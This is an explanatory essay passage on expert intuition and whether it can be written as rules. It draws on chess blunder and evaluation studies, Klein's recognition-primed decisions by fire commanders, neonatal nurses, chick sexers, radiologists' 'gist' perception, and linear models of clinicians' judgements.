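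In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared top grandmasters' rapid and blindfold games, from six years of a tournament in Monaco, with games the same players had played against each other at normal speed. In blindfold games the players cannot see the board. Chabris and Hearst counted a move as a blunder if a strong chess program rated it at least a pawn and a half worse than the best move.

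| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders from normal to rapid play "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence that look-ahead matters. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet replied that the players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, fewer than two extra per thousand moves. He argued that they should have played much worse if look-ahead were the key to their skill.

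That does not follow, because the number of positions to examine grows rapidly with each turn a player looks ahead. If the player considers three moves at every turn, each further turn triples the number. Examining a sixth as many positions therefore shortens the look-ahead by less than two turns, and the loss in playing strength could be small even if the player relied on look-ahead alone. Gobet makes a better point when he says that nobody can call the increase large or small without knowing how often weaker players blunder. He also notes that top players lose more games through a series of small errors than through blunders. If so, a count of blunders may understate how much worse they play in faster games.

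The difference between rapid and blindfold games was too small to be reliable. Masters evidently do not need to see the pieces to play well, although Gobet suspects they may have played more cautiously when blindfolded.

### Patterns inside look-ahead: SEARCH

These studies try to separate recognition from look-ahead, but a player who imagines a new position can recognise patterns in that one too. Gobet built this idea into SEARCH, a model he described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*. The player first tries to recognise a chunk or template. If one comes to mind, it suggests a move, and the player imagines the resulting position and repeats the process. Otherwise, the player falls back on rules of thumb. The imagined board gets fuzzier as the line goes on, and every step takes time.

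SEARCH uses the number of chunks and templates a player knows to compute how far ahead the player will look and how many moves the player will examine per minute. It does not choose moves on a real board. Stored patterns deepen look-ahead because moves come to mind without effort and templates help repair the fading mental image, but they also shorten it because a player who recognises an imagined position as good or bad can stop there.

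Overall, depth in the model rises as a power function of skill. If the exponent is below one, depth rises quickly at first and then more slowly. This could explain why de Groot, who mainly compared grandmasters with players who were already strong, found so little difference in how far they looked ahead.

The model predicts that for a player with 150,000 chunks, which Gobet takes as roughly grandmaster level, 62 per cent of the moves considered come from templates, 23 per cent from chunks and 15 per cent from rules of thumb. These percentages were not measured in grandmasters. The figure of 150,000 chunks is three times the one given in textbooks.

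Later experiments found both fast recognition and more look-ahead than de Groot had found. In *Adaptive expert decision making* by Campitelli and Gobet (2004), a grandmaster with at most ten seconds per position solved nearly half the problems, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. Stronger players also looked further ahead on complex positions, and strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players use look-ahead or rapid evaluation depending on what the task requires. *Expertise in complex decision making*, by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players, who thought aloud over two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the rest, and everyone searched much faster than players in the older studies.

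So a master's quick judgement and slow analysis are hard to separate. This counts against the Dreyfuses' view that experts no longer rely on analysis. They accepted that experts sometimes analyse, but did not explain how a player would use an intuition about the whole position to choose which lines to examine. SEARCH explains this, at least in outline.

### Judging a whole position in five seconds

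Choosing a move is a poor test of whether a player understands the whole board, because the best move may depend on only one part of it. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) instead asked players which side stood better. The 63 players ranged from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, including one rated above 2800. Each player saw 56 positions from recent professional games, for five seconds per position. After each position disappeared, the player rated it on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black, through equality, to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers measured how many steps each rating was from the evaluation given by the chess program Fritz 12.

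The positions were spread evenly over the seven steps, so we can calculate how well someone would do without looking at the board. The first two rows of the table contain this calculation.

| Who is judging | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|
| Someone who picks a step at random | 2.29 |
| Someone who always answers "equal" | 1.71 |
| Candidate masters (rated 2000–2199) | 1.58 |
| Masters (2200–2399) | 1.52 |
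| International players (2400–2599) | 1.39 |
| World-class players (2600 and above) | 1.17 |

Players' ratings accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in their errors. Stronger players did not take longer to answer, and most answers came within two and a half seconds. Skill predicted accuracy even among answers given less than a second after the board disappeared. Players can therefore judge a whole position quickly, and this ability keeps improving with skill up to the highest level.

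After five seconds, even a grandmaster has only a rough idea of who is winning. Candidate masters, who are far better than nearly everyone who plays chess, had an error only about 8 per cent lower than that of someone who always answers "equal". The world-class group's error was about a third lower. The comparison is a little harsh, since a player who correctly sees that White is better but exaggerates the advantage gets no credit for naming the right side.

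Chassy and colleagues also tested whether players build this judgement from parts. Half of their positions had about 16 pieces and half about 25. They reasoned that players who assemble chunks need longer for a crowded board, so they would make more mistakes on it in the same five seconds, while players who grasp the whole at once should do equally well on both. The average error was 1.31 steps on the simpler boards and 1.50 on the crowded ones, which they took as evidence against the Dreyfuses.

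The result is weaker evidence than they suggest. Crowded positions offer more possible moves, so their true value is harder to judge by any method. Even an evaluator that took in every square at once could make more mistakes on them. To show that players add one part after another, an experiment would have to vary the viewing time and check whether crowded boards need more of it.

The small advantage that masters keep on random boards is better evidence that they see a position in parts, as the Psychonomic Society noted in *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. On real boards, too, masters' eyes move from one place to another during the five seconds, and CHREST reproduces those movements by building up its picture of the board one part at a time. This is evidence against a reply that a supporter of the Dreyfuses could make, that masters fall back on parts only when there is no whole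 to see.

Masters do sometimes treat the entire board as one unit when they describe positions or sort them into groups. Gobet and Chassy accept this and argue that these units grow out of smaller ones. A template may cover most of the board, but the player learned it by joining chunks and recognises it from a few of its pieces. On this account, the Dreyfuses correctly describe how a position looks to a master but are wrong that nobody can analyse how that impression forms.

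### Reasons and rules

The philosopher Barbara Montero rejects the Dreyfus view on different grounds in *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, a 2011 paper on chess written with C. D. A. Evans. Hubert Dreyfus accepted that masters analyse, but he thought that all their analysis rested on an intuitive perception that involved no reasoning. Montero and Evans argued that this perception is itself rational. A master who feels that Black is in trouble sees a weak square or an exposed king, and can give and defend these as reasons.

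The Dreyfus side answers that experts deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar or when they doubt an intuition, but rarely in ordinary play. Dreyfus held that the reasons a master gives afterwards may be a reconstruction and need not have guided the move. The fielders who confidently gave a false account of their own gaze show that people do make such mistakes, but this shows only that a master's stated reasons could be false. Nor does a fast move prove that the player had no reasons for it.

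The evidence favours Montero's view that deliberation improves expert play. In a 2012 experiment by J. H. Moxley and colleagues, which Chassy and colleagues describe, players had five minutes to think about each position. In complex positions, players at every level tended to settle on a better move than the first one they thought of.

Whether anyone could write the intuition down is a harder question, and timing the players cannot answer it. Chassy and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they consider whether their players might have applied the criteria in chess manuals, such as king safety, material, piece activity and control of the centre. They think the players did not, because merely counting up to 24 pieces at the speed of ordinary speech would take more than five seconds, and because manuals rarely explain how to combine the criteria, for example whether extra space makes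 up for an exposed king.

This is a good argument against the idea that masters recite a checklist, but it does not rule out another kind of written rule. A player can see that one side is a rook ahead without counting every piece, and can give weight to an exposed king without knowing how much. A formula that combined the manuals' criteria with suitable weights might predict the verdicts quite well, even if no player had ever thought of it. The study collected about 3,500 verdicts, which would be enough to test such a formula, but it compared them only with the computer's evaluations.

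## Fire commanders, nurses, chick sexers and radiologists: cues that experts do not state

A researcher who studies chess can list everything on the board and then ask which parts a master uses, but nobody has such a list for a burning house or a sick baby. Before researchers can write a rule for judgements like these, they have to find out which cues the expert responds to, and the expert often cannot name them.

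### Fire commanders

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began to study how fire commanders decide what to do. They found that commanders usually thought of one option and used it. Standard theories held that people list the options, score each one on several criteria and take the one with the highest total. That seemed too slow for a fire, so Klein's team had wrongly guessed that commanders would cut the list to two options and compare those, as Kahneman and Klein recalled in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

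Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went through the timeline with him, asking at each point what he had noticed, what else he could have done and why he did what he did. They asked first about rules and deliberate comparisons, and tried other explanations only when the officer could offer neither. The interviews yielded 32 incidents with 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently.

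The officers rarely felt that they had decided anything. At 127 of the 156 decision points, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They compared options at 18 points and had to invent one at the other 11. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was far outside the local firefighters' experience. By their own estimates, the officers spent less than a minute on 132 of the decisions.

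Klein and colleagues turned these accounts into the *recognition-primed decision* model. In this model, the commander uses cues such as the colour of the smoke, along with his knowledge of how fires spread, to recognise the situation as typical of a kind he knows. He then knows what to aim for, what should happen next and what people normally do in such a case. He considers the most typical action first and, if he has time, imagines carrying it out at this scene. If it seems to work, he gives the order. If he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he cannot fix it, he moves on to the next most typical action. When events do not unfold as he expected, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

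One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging from the supports of a road sign. Two firefighters were holding on to her. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. The next standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he could find no simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind. He had considered four possibilities, one at a time, in under a minute.

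The belt was sized for a firefighter in a thick coat, so the woman slipped out of it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised later that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer treat rope as a main rescue tool. A commander who stops at the first workable action does not find out whether a later one would have been better.

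The recognition step in this model resembles Simon's productions, in which a familiar pattern brings an action to mind. The imagined rehearsal is more like a chess player's look-ahead, and Klein and colleagues compared it to the way de Groot's grandmasters explored a favourite move. So only part of a commander's quick decision is intuitive in the sense of having no steps he can report.

The interviews are weaker evidence than they appear from the numbers. The researchers often had to supply the alternatives themselves, including some that only a novice would consider, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. An officer may have compared options and forgotten doing so. The study also did not measure whether the decisions were good. Klein and colleagues regarded what people say about their own thinking as a source of hypotheses, which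 seems the right way to treat these results.

The model describes how a commander uses his knowledge but contains very little of that knowledge. Klein and colleagues looked for rules that a complete novice could safely follow and found none. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is good advice, but it takes skill to know when a roof is about to collapse. They did identify some of the cues. When water reaches the seat of a fire, for example, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, and if it does not, the fire is probably burning somewhere else. Other cues were hard to put into words. A roof with a fire beneath it feels spongy, but every roof feels spongy to a beginner, and firefighters learn the difference only by walking on both kinds.

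In one case from the study, an officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought he had noticed a mismatch, since a fire that produces so much heat should be noisy and respond to water. Their explanation is convincing and easy to turn into a rule, but they based it on a single case after they knew how it ended.

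### Neonatal nurses

In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who care for newborns in intensive care about particular incidents. Some of the nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, the study included 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience.

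The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. They could say more when the researchers asked about specific babies, and the researchers compiled a range of signs and patterns from their answers. Kahneman and Klein say that "some" of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature but do not give a number, so it is hard to tell whether the nurses knew a few extra signs or had a largely unwritten body of knowledge. A few signs were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults. The nurses probably did not learn these in general medical training, which suggests that they learned them by observing the babies.

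In related work, Crandall and another colleague confirmed the signs with nurses at a different hospital and used them to build a training programme, which spread widely. The nurses could therefore put much of what they knew into words when asked in the right way, but those words may not be enough to detect an infection. We also can't tell from an interview about infections a nurse detected how often she was just as worried about a baby who turned out to be well.

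A list of signs does not include a rule for using them. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, another dangerous disease of newborns, which affects the bowel. All of its early signs are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay in intensive care, so experienced nurses follow small changes over time and look for signs that appear together. The textbooks did little to teach this skill.

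An invented example shows why clusters matter. Suppose a healthy baby shows each of five signs on one day in ten, independently of the others. At least one sign will appear on about four days in ten, so a nurse who reacted to every sign would often raise false alarms. Three or more will appear together on only about one day in 117. "Worry when three signs appear together" would be a good heuristic, but a list of the signs would not include it. A real nurse also has to weigh how strong each sign is and whether it is getting worse.

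### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, before they spend money feeding birds that will never lay. A professional chick sexer gently squeezes the bird to open its vent and looks at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent of them right. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that they often claim to have no idea how they do it.

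The psychologist Irving Biederman tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between the beads of male and female chicks, using photographs of nine of each. Other psychologists he asked couldn't find it either. Then he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987, *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*) watched Carlson work, interviewed him and asked him to circle the critical part of each photograph. Inside the circles, they saw that male beads bulged outwards while female beads were flat or curved inwards. They drew the two shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that this was the difference.

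The expert showed the observers where to look, and they put the difference into words themselves. Some sexers already used similar words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the five professionals the researchers interviewed separately remembered seeing a simple diagram of the shapes in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their answers.

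Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. They instructed readers to find the two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends, or slightly above. A male bead there would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female one would be flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. They added that males were usually larger, but not always, and included sketches of both sexes.

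Students and staff with no experience of chick sexing judged the 18 photographs before and after reading the sheet. Five professionals judged the same photographs. The set contained many rare types, so Biederman and Shiffrar also estimated how each group would do if each type were as common as it is in commercial flocks.

| Who judged the photographs | Correct, all 18 counted equally | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
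|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Sixteen novices at another university tried the photographs twice without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Practice alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

The sheet also changed which photographs the novices got wrong. The correlation between how hard each photograph was for novices and how hard it was for professionals rose from 0.21 before they read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards. This is better evidence than accuracy that the professionals use the same cue, because a different method could score just as well and fail on different birds. It is not conclusive, because a photograph that hides the signs of a bird's sex will mislead people whatever method they use, and with only 18 photographs, a few of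 these could raise the correlation considerably.

Some of the photographs were misleading. They came from articles written in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate unusual types, and in one, an inward-curving female bead looked as if it bulged outwards. All five professionals called that bird a male. None of them had seen photographs of chicks' genitals before. With a live chick, a sexer who is unsure can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape, which is impossible with a photograph. So the result does not mean that a minute's reading makes a novice better than a professional. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their novices could match a professional in a hatchery, where they would also have to learn to handle the birds.

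The accuracy the job required shows how much the rule leaves out. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2 per cent of the time to earn anything. A novice who was 89.8 per cent accurate would have lost about $27 on every thousand chicks. At 99.4 per cent, the average best performance the professionals reported, a sexer would have made nearly $8.

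Professional chick sexers said they needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy but several years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their best. They spent most of that time learning rare types. One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that experts remember these types individually because the usual difference in shape is hard to see in them. If so, the skill consists of one simple rule that works for most birds and a long list of exceptions, much of which nobody has written down. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that an album of the rare types would help beginners learn them faster.

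Chick sexing may also be unusually easy to describe. There are only two possible answers, cutting the bird open settles any doubtful case, and one feature separates most males from most females. It also helps that this feature is a type of shape. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and curvature change with the viewpoint. Biederman and Shiffrar gave a similar example of seven NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks, which a reader could sort perfectly by checking whether the back of the turret was completely rounded. They accepted that some tasks have no such feature, and that people then have to compare the whole object with remembered examples or combine many cues.

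### A glimpse of a mammogram

Reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, may be one of those tasks. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment in which Evans and colleagues briefly showed radiologists and novices pairs of images, one of each breast. In some pairs, one breast had a subtle mass or distortion of a kind that even experts often miss with unlimited time. Radiologists could tell abnormal pairs from normal ones better than chance after seeing them for a quarter of a second, but novices could not.

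The experimenters measured this with *d′*, which is zero for guessing and rises as the viewer gets better at telling the two kinds of image apart. The radiologists scored about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds. If normal and abnormal pairs were equally common and the radiologists favoured neither answer, these scores would correspond to about 64 and 69 per cent correct, which is clearly better than guessing but far too low for a diagnosis.

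In another part of the experiment, the radiologists saw each image for half a second and then clicked on a blank outline of the breast to mark the abnormality. They still detected abnormalities better than chance but located them no better than chance. Evans and colleagues concluded that a glance gives a radiologist an overall impression, or *gist*, that contains no information about location.

That conclusion is in dispute. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an experiment by Carrigan and colleagues in which a quarter of a second was enough for breast-screening radiologists to detect and locate a mass. The paper also describes an indirect test that used other medical images, radiographs shown for a fifth of a second. Small nodules drew radiologists' attention to their position, even though they were irrelevant to the task, but had no such effect on other people.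 How much a radiologist learns about location may therefore depend on the kind of abnormality and the type of test.

Stronger evidence for an overall impression comes from images with no visible tumour. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan and colleagues (2018) used mammograms that radiologists had reported as normal, from women whose cancer came to light two years later. At a glance, radiologists could distinguish some of them from the mammograms of women who had never had a cancer diagnosis. They also did better than chance with images of the healthy-looking breast of women with a visible cancer in the other. The effect did not depend on breast density or on the type, size or position of the lesion.

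Radiologists could not do this by responding to a small, half-noticed lump, so the signal is probably some property of the tissue as a whole. These experiments do not show what that property is. "Gist" is only a name for it, and nobody could follow it as instructions the way Biederman's novices followed their sheet. To write such a sheet, researchers would have to find a visible property that differs between the two sets of images, then show that changing it changes what radiologists report after a glimpse.

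The experiments also don't show whether a trained network has captured the same signal. A network that predicted cancer from apparently normal mammograms would show that the images contain useful information, but it might use different information from the radiologists. A better test would check whether the network and the radiologists rate the same images as suspicious, much as Biederman and Shiffrar compared mistakes on individual photographs. Even if the ratings matched closely, researchers would still have to explain how the network judges the images, though they could inspect and alter its workings.

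### When to trust an intuition

If an expert cannot give reasons for a judgement, other people need another way to decide whether to believe it. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, examined this question with Klein, who had spent much of his praising what it can do. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

They named two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs reliably connected to what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Fires and infections usually give some early warning, so a commander or a nurse can learn to recognise it. Long-term political developments are too complex for that, and in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experienced experts forecast them no better than ordinary newspaper readers did. Valid cues can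 still be uncertain, as in poker, where players learn to recognise good bets even though they lose many of them.

Experience alone is not enough to produce reliable intuition, because the feedback may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud.

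Kahneman and Klein also warn against relying on how confident the expert feels. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as confident about each new candidate. People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a shortcut that fits the case badly.

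Neither condition requires the expert to be able to explain the judgement. A small child reliably recognises a dog without being able to say what makes it one. The rule behind a poor judgement may also be easy to state. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her average grade, most people choose one as impressive as her early reading. That rule is simple, but it predicts badly because early reading is only weakly related to grades many years later. Psychologists have also fitted simple formulas to the decisions of clinicians whose diagnoses were often wrong.

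If an expert cannot explain a judgement, that is no reason to trust it or to dismiss it, and a clear explanation does not make a judgement accurate. Checking accuracy requires comparing judgements with outcomes, as hatcheries did when they counted their sexers' mistakes.

Kahneman and Klein insist that valid cues must be "specifiable, at least in principle", even if the expert does not know them. This demand is weaker than it may seem. A computer could meet it by specifying a signal in a mammogram as the brightness of thousands of points, each with its own weight, but a radiologist would still have nothing to tell a student.

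## Clinical judges: formulas that copy an expert

An observer can describe an expert's judgement without asking the expert to explain it. The observer records the cues and the expert's verdict in each of a few hundred cases, and a computer looks for a formula that predicts the verdicts from the cues. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article on farming by Henry Wallace, a future US Vice-President, who wanted to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists later applied the idea to clinicians and found that the formula often predicted better than the clinician it copied.

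### How to model a judge

Suppose a doctor estimates how long each of 200 patients will stay in hospital, knowing only their age, temperature and blood pressure. A researcher can try to reproduce the estimates with a weighted sum:

estimate = a + w₁ × age + w₂ × temperature + w₃ × blood pressure

A computer chooses the values of a, w₁, w₂ and w₃ that bring the formula as close as possible to the doctor's 200 estimates. Psychologists call the fitted formula a model of the judge. The fitting doesn't use the patients' actual lengths of stay, so the researcher can finish it before any patient is discharged.

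Once the patients have left, the researcher can fit a second weighted sum, this time to the real lengths of stay. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had pictured cues as a lens between a person and the thing that the person judges. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond, Ledyard Tucker and others turned this picture into the *lens model equation*:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

All five letters stand for correlations:

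- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the verdicts and the real outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how closely the judge behaves like a formula.
- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
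- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the part of each outcome that the one formula misses and the part of each verdict that the other misses.

If R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. The second is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, so the doctor's accuracy is 0.48. If the formula replaces the doctor, R_s becomes 1 and the second part becomes 0. The accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

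The formula predicts better than the doctor it copies, although it uses no information that the doctor lacks. People get tired, bored and distracted, and may judge the same case differently on different days. These fluctuations are unrelated to how long a patient will stay, so they can only lower the doctor's accuracy. Each weight in the formula is based on all 200 estimates, so the fluctuations largely cancel out, and the formula applies the weights in the same way every time. It still reproduces the doctor's mistaken beliefs, such as giving too much weight to temperature.

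The formula also leaves out whatever the doctor knew that a weighted sum of these cues cannot express, and C measures how much of that knowledge was correct. The doctor may have noticed something the researcher did not record, such as that a patient lives alone, or may have combined the cues in a way no sum can, such as by worrying about a high temperature only in old people. In the example, the doctor would do better than the formula only if C were above 0.225.

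C can be low even when the doctor does more than add up cues. It will be near zero if the doctor follows an elaborate rule that has no bearing on the outcome, and random errors in the verdicts also lower it. R_s, which psychologists often call consistency, is ambiguous too. It falls below 1 both for a careless judge and for one who reliably follows a rule that is not a sum. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask for verdicts on the same cases twice.

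### Goldberg's clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) wanted to help people like the psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how much danger each caller is in but rarely learns what happened next. Without recorded outcomes, researchers can't fit a formula to predict them, but they can fit one to the psychologist's ratings. To test whether this would help, Goldberg needed a task where he knew the right answers.

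The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected personality profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, all clearly diagnosed with either neurosis or psychosis. Each profile consisted of eleven scores from a questionnaire called the MMPI. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the eleven scores to each clinician's ratings.

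The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's output correlated 0.31. The lens model equation shows where the difference came from. On average, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08, so the first part of the equation comes to about 0.24 and the second adds about 0.05. The model's perfect consistency raises the first part to 0.31, which slightly more than makes up for losing the second.

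Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The models were usually more accurate even on profiles Goldberg had not used to build them. When he built each model from half the profiles and compared it with the clinician on the other half, the model was more accurate 86 per cent of the time. When he built it from only a tenth of the profiles, it was still more accurate 72 per cent of the time.

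The improvement was small, and each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the diagnoses. In one of the seven hospital samples, the clinicians clearly did better than their models. But a weighted sum should have done badly on this task, since clinicians believed that the difference between neurosis and psychosis lay in the pattern of the scores. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached a correlation of 0.44, while the best clinician reached 0.39.

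Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average reached 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports the inconsistency explanation, because averaging already cancels out individual slips and leaves little for a formula to remove.

### Random weights

Goldberg thought that a model separates the clinician's strategy from the noise around it. Dawes pointed out that nobody had tested whether the strategy mattered. Any formula is perfectly consistent, so the test required comparing the clinician's weights with other weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan made up 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks. They put the cues on a common scale and chose the sizes of the weights at random, but kept their directions correct, so that good test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor.

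The table gives the average correlation with the right answer.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
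| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both. The last column overstates how accurate the best possible weights are, because they were tested on the same cases used to calculate them. On new cases they scored 0.57 for students' grades and 0.38 for professors' ratings, both lower than the scores for equal weights.

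The reason is that different sets of weights give very similar results as long as the signs are right. If X and Y are unrelated cues, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though each gives more weight to a different cue. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as two signs of the same illness might, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93.

A formula that accurately copies an expert's judgments does not show that the expert weights the cues well. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and knowing which way they point, but bad at combining them. His clearest example is a study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They rated several features of each sample and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that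 combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features predicted survival.

These comparisons begin after someone has chosen the cues. The researchers who interviewed neonatal nurses could not have used random weights until they had a list of signs.

### Results across many tasks

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 78 papers, which covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and that of their models was 0.64. The version published in 2008 covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

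The average value of C was only 0.05, but this is weak evidence that the formulas miss little of what experts know, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero wherever a paper gave no value for C. Zero is a reasonable assumption for laboratory tasks in which the experimenters had calculated the right answers from the cues, but not necessarily for experts at work. In tasks that involved experts, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves than when researchers supplied them.

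The experts therefore knew something that the formulas did not capture. According to the lens model equation, a judge with the experts' average figures would gain about 0.06 in accuracy from this knowledge but lose about 0.09 through inconsistency, so the formula would still be slightly more accurate.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people learned such tasks best when told how the cues relate to the outcome, which fits the success of the one-page instructions for sexing chicks. They found no evidence that it helped to tell people the right answer after each case or to show them their own fitted weights.

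The most recent meta-analysis of such models, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), covers 35 studies of realistic decisions and excludes any in which the judges received feedback. ("Bootstrapping" is the usual name for replacing a judge with a model of that judge.) The models again did better overall. Karelaia and Hogarth had found that the models' advantage shrinks when the judges have more expertise, but Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence of this.

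Some judges did beat their models. In one study, clinicians who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot responses were 0.14 to 0.17 more accurate than their models. In another, insurance managers who predicted which salesmen would succeed beat their models by 0.08. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* reports that researchers underestimate the models' success when they do not correct for measurement error.

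A judge can also appear to beat a model because the researcher built the model badly. In a study by Robert Libby, which Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the companies, and the models built to copy them were right about 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and rebuilt the models. Of the rebuilt models, 72 per cent beat the officers they copied. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the companies correctly, which was better than the average officer or model in Libby's analysis.

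The method also works for people who are not experts. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in various cities for each month of the year. Nobody learned the right answers. Models fitted to the estimates were more accurate than the estimates, and the improvement was greatest for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the task was hardest.

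### What a good fit proves

As with the gaze heuristic, a formula's good fit does not show how the expert reaches a verdict. Hoffman (1960) explained this in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* with an example from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Hoffman therefore called a formula *paramorphic* if it reproduces a judge's verdicts without necessarily describing the process behind them.

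He also gave a mathematical example in which one judge adds two positive numbers, X and Y, and another calculates the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. They always get the same answer, although the second does much more work.

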